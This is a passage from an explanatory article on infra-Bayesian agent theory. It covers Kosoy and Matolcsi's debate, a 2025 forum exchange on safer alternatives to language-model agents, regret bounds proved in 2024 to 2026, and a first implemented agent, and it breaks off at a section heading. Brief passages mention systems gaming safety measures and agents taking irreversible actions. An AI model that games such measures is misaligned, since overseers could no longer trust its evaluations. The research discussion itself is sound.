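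Kosoy also hopes that a mathematical theory of deep learning will reveal how trained networks approximate ideal agents. She has written that a fairly good theory will more likely than not exist within a decade. Matolcsi would welcome one but doubted that it would connect trained networks to ideal agents. He expected even a very successful theory of the human brain to describe something quite different from any idealized model, and he guessed that the same was true of neural networks. Nobody has such a theory for brains or neural networks, so both Kosoy and Matolcsi are relying on intuition on this point.

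### Which ideal a trained agent would approach

If trained agents do approach some ideal, it may not be the infra-Bayesian one. Matolcsi discussed this issue when answering readers' questions about *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, which he wrote after John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, publicly asked for an explanation of the framework. One reader argued that worst-case reasoning must lose reward whenever nobody is working against the agent, so training on data with few adversaries should favor agents that reason like Bayesians.

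In Gelb's betting example, the infra-Bayesian Ingrid passes up five cents a round if Omega chooses its questions at random, so training with only random questioners would reward the behavior of Bob, the Bayesian. An infra-Bayesian with a suitable prior could learn that the questions are random and start betting, but training would still not favor it over Bob.

Matolcsi expected Kosoy to answer that pure Bayesianism is not an available alternative, because its hypotheses must describe the world completely. He thought neither ideal was fully attainable. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses have the advantage of needing less detail, but the reader was right that the agent is unnecessarily paranoid. He guessed that only the basic Bayesian idea, that an agent roughly updates on evidence, would help anyone understand how an AI thinks.

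A defender of infra-Bayesianism elsewhere on the forum predicted the opposite. This commenter expected an infra-Bayesian prior to do better than Solomonoff's prior with the same limited computing time, because the infra-Bayesian prior can use partial models of the world. The claim could in principle be tested, but only with versions of both that a computer can run. Matolcsi noted in 2023 that there had been little research on how much computation infra-Bayesian agents need, because more basic questions were still open.

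Kosoy guessed that infra-Bayesianism might be a better standard of rationality than Bayesianism, one that highly optimized agents would come to meet even though they violated the Bayesian standard. Much of Matolcsi's position is compatible with this guess, because he thought the first AI to threaten the world might not be highly optimized.

### Discoveries that nobody foresaw

Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could ever complete the theory well enough to rely on it. In their discussions, Kosoy sometimes answered objections to physicalism with arguments from physics. For instance, quantum mechanics seems to rule out Boltzmann brains, which are minds formed by random fluctuations, so a physicalist AI might not need to worry about them. Kosoy also argued that a vacuum collapse that would destroy the universe is either impossible or bound to happen, so an AI would have no reason to become obsessed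 with preventing it.

Kosoy and Matolcsi agreed that nobody should launch a powerful AI based on such arguments. Kosoy said the arguments might be completely wrong, and hoped that researchers would know what they were doing once they understood such questions much better. Matolcsi thought more such questions would always arise, including some that depend on discoveries nobody has yet imagined. As he understood her plan, she would deal with this by proving that the AI behaves acceptably in every scenario, so its designers would not have to anticipate particular ones. He thought such a proof was possible but unlikely for an AI that maximizes a fixed set of values.

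Matolcsi preferred an AI that would report its discovery of Boltzmann brains, explain why it thought they mattered, and let people decide what to do. He would also feel safer if its goals were short-term and local. Such an AI would need less theory in advance, because people could respond to surprises as they came up. But it would have to remain willing to defer to people after a surprise, and he acknowledged that corrigibility has its own problems.

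### The 2025 exchange about language models

The question of relevance came up again in 2025, by which time AI agents were usually built on large language models. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, posted a list of research priorities that called for a safer kind of AI, which the leading companies could switch to if they saw warning signs in their current systems. His options ranged from small changes to current methods, through scaling up infra-Bayesianism, to inventing a new theory. He described infra-Bayesianism as an existing theory that would need a "totally groundbreaking implementation". Under his proposal, researchers would then show that the new system was safer on several measures where existing systems had failed, without designing it to game those measures.

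One commenter doubted that an implementation able to compete with language models would look much like the theory. The commenter was apparently Cole Wyeth, a computer science doctoral student at the University of Waterloo. The commenter planned to test a related idea in May at ARENA, an AI safety training course, which fits Wyeth's description of a final project for that course in *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (2025).

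Wyeth expected a competitive version to adjust the later stages of training, or the software around the model, so that an agent generalized more cautiously. He expected this because a language model learns to predict text during its initial training and already picks up new patterns from the text in front of it. He could not see what infra-Bayesianism would add to pure prediction, though he allowed that this might be his own lack of imagination. He was also pessimistic that theorems about environments without traps would help build a safe language-model agent. These theorems assume that every mistake is recoverable, but such an agent can delete files or send messages irreversibly.

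Wyeth argued that if researchers took only a general pessimism about uncertainty from the theory, fewer of its theorems would apply to the resulting approach. He thought Michael Cohen's work on pessimistic agents sometimes did this already, using infra-Bayesianism at most for intuition. He meant this as something to consider when choosing which parts of the theory to develop, not as a criticism of it.

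Kosoy replied that she didn't usually regard safer language-model agents as a route to aligned AI. Her best guess at a route was Physicalist Superimitation, but she thought researchers needed a theory of agents before they could be confident about which method was most promising. She refused to speculate in public about heuristic implementations because the subject seemed "exfohazardous", meaning that spreading the information could be dangerous. Wyeth accepted this but said they could then make no meaningful progress on the point.

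Her caution is consistent with her earlier advice against practical implementations, since a technique that makes agents more capable could help people who have no plan for aligning them. It also leaves outsiders unable to judge whether she has an answer to Wyeth. Without a public proposal, his expectation that most of the mathematics would be lost in practice remains unchallenged and untested.

Demski thought Wyeth lacked imagination in assuming that a competitive system had to be a modified language-model agent. Current agents learn by having whole chains of reasoning rewarded or penalized, which he compared to model-free reinforcement learning, where an agent learns which actions lead to reward without building an explicit model of the world. He suggested neural networks that work more like model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent learns such a model and plans with it. People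 could inspect the model separately from the plans, which should make the system more transparent. This design fits infra-Bayesianism better than a modified language-model agent does, because the theory requires an explicit set of hypotheses. Demski called the idea very speculative. Wyeth thought such a system would struggle to catch up with language models and might by default be less transparent than they are, though he allowed that an infra-Bayesian design could be an exception.

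Other participants doubted that companies would switch even if a safer system existed. One asked for a historical case of people deliberately developing a less competitive technology because it was safer. Others pointed to explosives, where chemists eventually found compounds both stable and effective, and to leaded petrol and asbestos, which many countries restricted once the harm was known. The questioner considered solar power the best example but doubted that deliberate policy had done much to make it competitive. The explosives case is closest to what Demski had in mind, and it depended on chemists having time to try many compounds.

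### How much time there is

Wyeth and Kosoy disagreed less than their first comments suggest. Wyeth was judging Demski's proposal on the assumption behind *AI 2027*, which would leave about two years to develop and scale up an alternative. Kosoy thought nobody was likely to reduce the risk noticeably in two years by any method, but she thought it more likely than not that over 15 years remained. Wyeth agreed that alignment needs a more rigorous theory of agency, and mainly doubted that anyone could complete one soon.

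Kosoy then explained what she meant by completing it. Information theory is complete in her sense because engineers can use it to design communication systems. Computational complexity theory is complete enough, because researchers know what complexity is and can determine it for many problems, even though they have not proved some of its central conjectures. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word than "complete", and Wyeth agreed with her clarification. This standard is considerably lower, since a usable theory need not answer every question about agents, but infra-Bayesianism was still well short of it.

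Matolcsi's argument also depends on timing, because he expects opaque methods to produce transformative AI before there is a training method that people understand. He conceded that it could make sense to hope for a long slowdown in AI and use it to move the field towards more understandable models. Much of the Napoleon argument does not apply to Kosoy's plan to design an AI from theory if transformative AI is at least 15 years away, but if it is two years away, the first dangerous systems will almost certainly come from current methods, and the theory can help only if it applies to them.

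Even 15 years would leave less than 15 years to develop the theory, because engineers would need some of that time to turn the finished theory into a working system. Wyeth's own views on timing have changed. He once guessed that human-level AI was decades away, in an essay he has since marked as no longer endorsed, and he later conceded a bet to Kokotajlo about the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

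Another commenter on Demski's list argued that theoretical work is worth doing even if people cannot finish it in time. AI systems may soon do much of the alignment research, and people could have them continue an unfinished agenda. Without such an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. On this view, clarifying a problem that is decades from practical use can still help within a few years.

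A participant objected that this does not suit Demski's goal, because a safer technology that is almost ready is very different from a few ideas that an AI might develop. The commenter replied that nobody could replace the largest language models within two years without AI help anyway, so the difference was one of degree. Another participant added that defining a new research area is among the longest projects researchers undertake, so people could still contribute to such work after AI had taken over much of the shorter work.

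The argument gives people a reason to state the problems of agency precisely, but it supports any well-defined agenda, not infra-Bayesianism in particular. It also requires people to check what the AI produces. A false theorem is relatively easy to catch, especially if a computer can verify the proof. It is harder to notice that a correct theorem rests on the wrong definition of an agent or of a user's values, and those definitions are the least developed part of Physicalist Superimitation.

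## Regret bounds proved in 2024–2026

Matolcsi complained in 2023 that infra-Bayesianism had few results about what its agents can achieve. Kosoy has since proved several, in one work with Appel (Diffractor) and two solo works. All three represent beliefs by sets, without the a-measures of the 2020 framework.

### What the bounds guarantee

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers hypotheses that give each action a credal set. Such a hypothesis is true if the outcome of an action always comes from some distribution in that action's set. The environment may use a different distribution each time, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Over *N* rounds, the agent's regret under a true hypothesis *M* is

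Regret = *N* × (highest reward that any action guarantees under *M*) − (lowest expected total reward of the agent in any environment that fits *M*)

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this quantity, given as a function of *N*. If the function grows more slowly than *N*, the agent's average reward approaches at least the amount that *M* guarantees. With a bound of 100√*N*, for example, the average shortfall is at most 0.1 after a million rounds and 0.01 after a hundred million.

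The guaranteed amount may be much less than the agent could have earned. Suppose a bird has two levers, and its only hypothesis is that the left lever gives an average reward of at least 0.4 and the right at least 0.3. The left lever actually gives 0.4 and the right 0.9. A bird that always steps on the left lever has no regret under this hypothesis, although it earns less than half of what it could. Now add the hypothesis that the right lever gives at least 0.8, which is also true. A bird with low regret under both hypotheses has to earn about 0.8 or more. More generally, Appel and Kosoy (2025) state in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis in a class earns at least roughly as much as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis in that class.

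The theorems weaken the realizability assumption but still require one of the hypotheses to be true. A hypothesis that allows any outcome is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward.

Kosoy's setting differs from two kinds of bandit problem that learning theorists had already studied. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms.

| Setting | What the agent may assume | Benchmark for regret |
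|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bandit | Each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards | The arm with the highest expected reward |
| Adversarial bandit | Rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round | The best single arm in hindsight |
| Imprecise bandit | Each arm has a fixed set of possible distributions | The arm with the highest guaranteed reward |

When there are only a few arms, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already achieve low regret in the imprecise setting, because the best single arm in hindsight earns at least as much as the best guarantee. But these algorithms learn more slowly the more arms there are. With infinitely many arms, they need the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, for example linearly. Kosoy requires only that the *set* of possible distributions depends on the arm regularly. The distribution chosen from that set, and so the reward, may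 change abruptly between similar arms.

### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy gives the example of an agent that sets a city's traffic lights once a day, choosing how long each stays red and green to minimize the time drivers spend waiting. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to a cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is constant, as is the expected number of trips to the beach and cinema combined. The split between beach and cinema is unpredictable, since it may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A hypothesis consists of the two constants, and its credal set contains every distribution of traffic that agrees with them.

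In this small case, the maximin solution is to use the same timings at both junctions. A leisure trip then causes the same average wait whether it goes to the beach or the cinema, so the split between the two no longer matters. The agent still has to learn the two constants, because they determine how to divide the time between the leisure roads and the crossing road.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out much of the set. It then discards the hypotheses that fit this average badly and repeats. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but pessimistic about what can happen under it. The optimism is useful because the agent either gets the reward the hypothesis guarantees or finds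 evidence against the hypothesis.

The main theorem requires each hypothesis to restrict only the average outcome, through linear equations that also depend linearly on the hypothesis's parameters. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with *N*, expected regret is then at most of the order of

*R* × (1/*S*) × *D*_Z² × *D*_W^(5/6) × √*N*

*D*_Z is the dimension of the space of parameters, and *D*_W is the number of independent equations. *R* resembles the condition number of a matrix. When *R* is large, pulling most arms may give very little information about the parameters that determine the best arm.

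*S* is the sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and the credal set restricts the average outcome to a straight line across the disc. If the line passes through the center, its length is 2 and *S* is 1, and moving it sideways by 0.01 hardly changes its length. If the line is 0.99 from the center, its length is only 0.28 and *S* is about 0.14, and moving it outwards by 0.01 shrinks it to a single point. So when *S* is small, a slight error about the parameters can cause a large error about the worst case.

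*R* and *S* are small in many natural problems. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and one unknown number. The probability of symptom C also depends on which of the other two symptoms are present, which adds four unknown numbers. Nobody can predict symptom B. Here *S* is 1 and *R* is at most 12.

Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which show how much regret is unavoidable. In any bound of the form "coefficient × √*N*", the coefficient must grow at least in proportion to *D*_Z, at least as fast as the cube root of *R*, and at least roughly as fast as the square root of 1/*S*. She does not know whether it has to depend on *D*_W.

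One of the lower bounds also shows why the theorem covers equations but not inequalities. In a limiting case of her example, each hypothesis restricts the average outcome only to one side of a plane. If outcomes vary in *D* directions, regret then grows at least roughly as fast as *N*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)). For *D* = 101 this is *N*^0.98, so halving the average regret per round could take 2^50 times as many rounds, about a quadrillion. This restriction is important because partial knowledge often takes the form of inequalities, such as a delivery robot's assumption that other drivers block at most a tenth of the roads.

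The upper bound is also looser than it needs to be. Ordinary linear bandits, where expected reward is a linear function of *D* unknown numbers, are a special case of Kosoy's setting. Her theorem gives them a regret bound of order *D*²√*N*, but Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade had already proved one of order *D*√*N*, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 unknown numbers, the bound in the thesis is therefore about 20 times larger than theirs.

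The constants are large too. In a linear bandit whose arms are the points of a circle, with rewards of −1 or 1, regret over a million rounds cannot exceed 2 million, because the agent cannot lose more than 2 per round. An explicit version of Kosoy's theorem gives a bound of about 19 million, and the older theorem gives about 5.7 million. Both theorems describe how regret grows in the long run, but their bounds are useless for predicting regret over a million rounds because they exceed the 2 million maximum.

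Regret can grow much more slowly if the hypotheses are clearly distinct. Kosoy defines a gap *g* as the smallest difference in predicted outcomes between the truth and any hypothesis that could lead the agent to choose a worse arm. If *g* is above zero, regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*. For repeated two-player zero-sum games, this improves on an earlier bound of order √*N*, but the coefficient is large. Even if each player has only two moves, it is about 2,600/*g*, before constants and further logarithmic factors.

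### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy asked more generally which classes of imprecise hypotheses an agent can learn. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The coefficient measures how much reward an agent may have to give up per round while it cannot yet tell the remaining hypotheses apart.

Suppose the bird estimates that each of its two levers gives a reward half the time, and it tries both equally often. Another hypothesis is that the left lever gives a reward with probability at least 1/2 + Δ. The bird will soon notice the difference if Δ is large, but if Δ is small it may take a long time to notice, while losing only Δ per round. The coefficient describes this trade-off. It is the greatest loss among hypotheses within a distance ε of the estimate, given the best way to choose actions.

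Distance here means Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For small Δ, the squared distance is about Δ²/2 on the left lever and zero on the right, so the average over the two levers is about Δ²/4. A hypothesis is therefore within distance ε when Δ is at most about 2ε, and the bird then loses at most about 2ε per round.

Sets of distributions required three changes to the definition:

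- The distance runs in one direction. A hypothesis that allows anything could have produced whatever the estimate predicts, so its distance from the estimate is zero, even though the estimate may be far more specific.
- The loss compares the hypothesis's guarantee with the reward expected under the estimate. The worst-case reward of the chosen action under the hypothesis no longer appears, because the environment need not behave as badly as the hypothesis allows.
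- The cutoff at ε is gradual. A hypothesis whose squared distance is 2ε² still counts, but with half the weight.

If *M̄* is the estimate and *M* a hypothesis, the resulting "fuzzy" coefficient is

dec_ε = min over *p*, max over *μ*, of **E**[*V*(*M*) − *f*(*a*)], subject to **E**[*D*²(*M̄*(*a*) → *M*(*a*))] ≤ ε²

*p* is the agent's distribution over actions *a*, and *μ* gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most 1. *V*(*M*) is the highest reward any action guarantees under *M*, *f*(*a*) is the reward the estimate predicts for *a*, and *D* is the one-way distance. The expectations use the weights *p* and *μ*.

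The agent repeatedly estimates what each action will lead to, then chooses its actions with the distribution *p* that solves this problem. Over *T* rounds its regret is at most

2*T* × dec_ε + α + 2*T*δ, where ε = √(β/*T*)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates have a total error of at most β and overstate the reward by at most α in total. The formula uses the coefficient for the least favorable estimate. If that coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, as it does for the bird, the first term grows only as √*T*, apart from the factor due to β.

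Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times *T*^*q*, for some *q* less than 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and accurate enough estimates are possible. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The bounds on how fast a class can be learned are less precise than this criterion, as the table below shows for three cases, leaving out estimation errors.

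| Coefficient shrinks as | Proven upper bound on regret | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | *T*^(1/2) | The theorem does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | *T*^(3/4) | *T*^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | *T*^(5/6) | *T*^(3/4) |

This answers much of the question of which hypotheses are learnable, which the 2020 articles had left open. Using the test still requires calculating the coefficient for the class in question, which can itself be a research problem.

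### A market of hypotheses and Garrabrant induction

To choose well, the agent needs estimates that are consistent with the true hypothesis and do not overstate the reward. With ordinary hypotheses, the first property ensures the second, but with imprecise hypotheses it does not. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7. If the arm always gives 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high in every round.

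Appel and Kosoy solve this with an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who starts with some wealth and bets against the market's odds whenever they disagree with the hypothesis. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning until it owned more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the total error must stay small. The pessimist limits overestimation in the same way, which rules out predicting 0.9 forever.

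For a finite class *H*, the total error is at most ln(2|*H*|/δ). This is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating, so using sets of distributions weakens the estimation bound only slightly. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays.

The market idea comes partly from Garrabrant induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed to handle uncertainty about mathematics. A Garrabrant inductor assigns prices to mathematical statements, such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", before anyone has proved or refuted them. It sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

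Appel and Kosoy describe their result as a tight connection between infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant induction, and see it as a sign that they are on the right path, because both theories grew out of work on uncertainty about mathematics. The connection is in method. Their theorems are about predicting the results of actions, not the truth of mathematical statements, and do not show that either theory follows from the other. Appel and Kosoy also think that a fuller theory of mathematical uncertainty will need metacognition, an agent's reasoning about its own reasoning.

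### Comparison with robust reinforcement learning and games

Appel and Kosoy applied their theory to two problems that already had regret bounds. One was Kosoy's imprecise linear bandit, where they reduced the bound's dependence on *D*_Z from quadratic to linear. The new bound grows with the number of dimensions at the same rate as the classical bound, which closes the gap left in her thesis.

The other was episodic reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves through a finite number of states and starts every episode from the same one. In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state and reward. An agent that has to learn these sets faces essentially the same problem as a player in a zero-sum game who doesn't know the rules and whose opponent picks a distribution from the set at every step.

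Earlier research on robust decision processes mostly assumed that the agent trains in a simulator. Each set contains all the distributions within a certain distance of the simulator's prediction, and the aim is a policy that still works if reality differs from the prediction by up to that distance. This requires an accurate simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns from the real environment, and its sets can have any convex shape. Appel and Kosoy found one earlier work in which the agent also learns from the real environment, but each set there is either a single distribution or already known to the agent.

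The closest precedent is work by Tian and colleagues on learning unknown games. They also used the reward that the agent can guarantee as their benchmark, because they proved that regret relative to the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Infra-Bayesianism's weaker benchmark is therefore partly a response to a proven impossibility.

Let *H* be the number of steps in an episode, *s* the number of states, *a* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

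- Tian and colleagues: *H*²(*sa*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3)
- Appel and Kosoy: *H*√(*s*³*aT*)

One factor of *H* in the older bound comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants, the new bound is lower only when *T* exceeds *s*⁷*a*, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. The new bound grows more slowly with time but depends much more heavily on the number of states.

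This result also covers hypotheses that consist of inequalities, which the thesis excluded. It is consistent with Kosoy's lower bound because the number of states here is finite and regret may grow with that number.

Appel and Kosoy claimed to have the best known bounds as of June 2025. Others are working on similar questions. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) includes a talk on logarithmic regret relative to the guaranteed reward in games and another on learning Markov games without full information about the opponent.

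### Predicting with sets of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, leaves out rewards and probabilities and considers prediction alone. COLT scheduled a talk on this paper for 30 June 2026. In each round, a learner sees an instance *x*, predicts a set of labels α, and then sees the actual label *y*. A hypothesis *h* specifies a set *h*(*x*) of labels that may occur. The prediction is correct if

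*y* ∈ α ⊆ *h*(*x*)

where *h* is the true hypothesis. The prediction must therefore include the label that occurs and exclude every label that the true hypothesis rules out. For instance, physics limits where a car can be one second from now, but within those limits the driver decides. A good prediction covers wherever the car actually goes and no place that it could not have reached.

The learner can be overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machines, and exactly one never fails. In each round somebody starts a machine, and the learner predicts either "works" or "works or fails". Predicting "works" is overconfident if the machine then fails, and predicting "works or fails" is underconfident if the machine is the reliable one. The learner detects overconfidence immediately, but it cannot detect underconfidence until it has identified the reliable machine.

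An opponent can exploit this. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and the opponent starts the same machine up to 100 times in a row. As soon as the learner predicts "works", the machine fails and the opponent moves on to the next one. If the learner predicts "works or fails" all 100 times, the machine turns out to be the reliable one, and all 100 predictions were mistakes. The learner therefore makes at least 100 mistakes, either one on each of 100 machines or 100 on a single machine. With an unlimited supply of machines, the same strategy forces about √*N* mistakes in *N* rounds.

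Kosoy also gives an algorithm with an explicit upper bound. It discards every hypothesis that the observations contradict. The remaining hypotheses start with equal weight, and whenever a prediction would be underconfident if a certain hypothesis were true, the algorithm multiplies that hypothesis's weight by a number μ slightly above 1. It includes a label in its prediction only if hypotheses with a large enough share of the weight allow it. The number of mistakes is at most

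[ln|*H*| + ½(*d* + 1)²(μ − 1)²*N*] / ln μ

where |*H*| is the number of hypotheses and *d* depends on which sets of labels they use. For the machines, *d* is 1. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the best μ is about 1.0186, and the bound is

(6.91 + 2 × 0.0186² × 10,000) / ln 1.0186 ≈ 750

The learner therefore errs in at most 7.5% of the rounds, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm. With this μ, it starts predicting "works" for a machine after about 158 starts in a row without a failure, if it has not yet tested the others. The best possible algorithm makes somewhere between 100 and 750 mistakes. Over a million rounds, a different bound is better. Some algorithm makes at most 999 mistakes, one fewer than the number of hypotheses, and an opponent with a million rounds can force all 999.

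For a finite set of labels, the paper's main theorem divides all classes of such hypotheses into three groups. As the number of rounds *N* grows, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √*N*, or equals *N*. The 1,000 machines belong to the first group, and an infinite supply of machines to the second. A class that allows every possible assignment of label sets belongs to the third, because past rounds then give no information about new instances. The classical theory, in which each instance has a single correct label, has no √*N* group.

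Learning theorists already knew of a similar division in "apple tasting", a problem in which a learner finds out whether it was right only if it makes one particular prediction out of two, just as a fruit sorter has to taste an apple to know if it is bad. Kosoy proved that each apple-tasting problem corresponds to an ambiguous learning problem with the same lowest achievable number of mistakes, so her theorem extends a known pattern to a wider setting.

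This paper is further from infra-Bayesianism than the others, since its learner does not act and its hypotheses contain no probabilities. It also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and Kosoy reports that the classical methods for dropping this assumption do not seem to work here. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines regret without the assumption, but for a related problem in which several labels may be correct and the learner names only one.

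### What remains unproved

None of the results on bandits and reinforcement learning comes with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy left computing time out of her analysis, and Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for reinforcement learning is not efficient. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same √*T* growth in regret.

The factory example shows that an algorithm can learn quickly even when it is far too slow to compute. If the number of machines rises from 1,000 to 2^100, about 10^30, the bound for 10,000 rounds increases only from 750 to about 2,400 mistakes, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. But the algorithm as written keeps a separate weight for each hypothesis, and no computer can store 10^30 weights. A richer description of the world could easily require even more hypotheses.

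The reinforcement learning bound also assumes that the agent observes the current state, so it does not cover partially observed environments, such as a room that a robot can only partly see. The bound depends on the number of states, which makes it of little use for an environment as large as the physical world.

Traps remain unsolved too. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a true hypothesis must hold after every possible history, including those in which the agent has already made a terrible mistake. Suppose one action permanently breaks a machine, after which every action yields zero reward. No true hypothesis can guarantee more than zero, because its credal sets must include what happens once the machine is broken. The theorem still applies, but an agent that breaks the machine in the first round has no regret. Starting each episode afresh avoids the problem only by assuming that no damage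 lasts beyond the episode.

None of the three works contains a theorem about alignment. Their agents maximize a known reward function that they can calculate from their observations. Physicalist Superimitation would have to infer its user's values, and its loss would depend on which computations the universe runs, which the agent cannot observe directly. No regret bound yet covers such an agent.

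## The first implemented agent, 2026

Nobody had run the agents that the regret bounds describe. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems that have few possible outcomes and are stateless, meaning that an action doesn't affect the situation the agent faces next.

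The work came from SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. In *SPAR Spring 2026*, Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced more than 130 projects for the February-to-May round. Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport, a geometric group theorist by training, led the infra-Bayesian stream, which had about 30 participants according to MATS's profile *Lorxus Rapoport*.

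Rapoport had complained in a blog post, *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025), that leading infra-Bayesian researchers were "bizarrely uninterested in actual implementational details" and kept to proofs about regret. Kosoy's reluctance was at least partly deliberate, since she had advised against practical implementations until the theory was further along. In the same post, Rapoport tentatively suggested why the theory should cope with predictors. If probabilities can add up to less than 1, receiving information and discarding it may not be equivalent to never receiving it, which might matter in puzzles where information hurts. Rapoport was unsure that the idea was coherent, and noted that Dempster–Shafer theory, another account of imprecise probability, has the same property.

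### How the agent works

An infradistribution usually contains infinitely many a-measures, but the agent stores only a few of them. The expected reward of a policy is linear in the a-measure, so its minimum over a convex set always occurs at an extreme point, a member that is not a mixture of other members. If a coin's probability of heads is anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the agent needs to store only 0.2 and 0.8. It also drops any point that can never give a lower value than another point. The 2020 update rule is also linear, apart from the final rescaling, so it creates no new extreme points and the agent can update the ones it has.

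Each a-measure assigns probabilities to whole histories, which would soon become too many to list. For independent levers like the bird's, the agent needs only the number of pulls *N* and the number of rewards *R*. If an a-measure mixes several possible reward probabilities *p*ᵢ with weights *c*ᵢ, the probability of a particular sequence is

Σ *c*ᵢ *p*ᵢ^*R* (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*N* − *R*)

For the bird that gives even odds to reward probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the probability of two rewards in two pulls is 0.3125, and that of three in three pulls is 0.21875. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of 0.7 that the next pull gives a reward after two rewards, the same answer as Bayes' rule.

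The agent has a finite list of candidate policies, including some that choose at random with fixed probabilities. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates each policy's expected reward under every stored a-measure and takes the lowest result as the policy's value.
2. It selects the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. The environment receives the policy as well as the action, so it can play the part of a predictor.
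3. It observes the outcome, updates the stored a-measures and rescales them.

Aryal and colleagues first tested the agent in a case where it should behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They gave it a single a-measure containing the same grid of reward probabilities, with the same uniform prior, as the Bayesian agent used. With only one a-measure, the agent has no worst case to select. On four two-armed bandits, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret when run with the same random seeds. This is good evidence that the code is correct in the Bayesian special case, but the paper's title makes a larger claim, that infra-Bayesian agents "outperform" classical ones for worst-case robustness.

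### Arms with unknown and changing odds

The evidence for that claim starts with a two-armed bandit problem in which each arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. An unknown process sets new probabilities each round, so past results don't help predict future ones. The agent knows only that the first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The guaranteed expected rewards are therefore 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always chooses the second arm.

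Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain the probabilities lie at one corner of the allowed range. An agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 takes the first arm. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent has a lower worst-case regret of 0.3 a round, which occurs when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

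But the first arm is better at only one of the four corners, so a Bayesian who is certain of any of the other three makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. So does a Bayesian with a uniform prior, who expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this last case, but argue that a Bayesian has to add a prior to the stated limits before it can act, while their agent can act on the limits alone. The designer therefore has less to supply, but this does not show that the agent performs better than a sensibly designed Bayesian.

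The agent does not achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret either. Suppose an agent takes the first arm with probability 3/8 each round, and the probabilities are set without advance knowledge of its individual draws. Its expected loss is 0.625 × 0.3 in one extreme case and 0.375 × 0.5 in the other, both about 0.19 a round. The maximin rule selects the policy with the highest guaranteed *reward*, which can have a larger worst-case regret than another policy.

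An existing algorithm for adversarial bandits would be a stronger baseline. In the long run, its average reward per round nearly matches that of the best single arm in hindsight. That is at least about 0.4, because the second arm always averages 0.4, and about 0.7 if the first arm keeps yielding 0.7. The infra-Bayesian agent would ignore the first arm even after it had given many high rewards. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an opponent could make that arm look attractive and then lower its reward whenever the agent chose it. But the adversarial bandit algorithm would learn to avoid the first arm in that case, so an agent can be safe in the long run without ignoring its experience.

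Since the agent never adjusts, its loss relative to the better arm can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Aryal and colleagues concede that their regret bounds are still linear, but consider them better than those of classical reinforcement learning. Such linear growth is consistent with the bounds that Kosoy and Appel proved, which compare the agent's reward with the guaranteed reward, so that an agent that always takes the second arm has no regret.

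### Newcomb's problem with everything known

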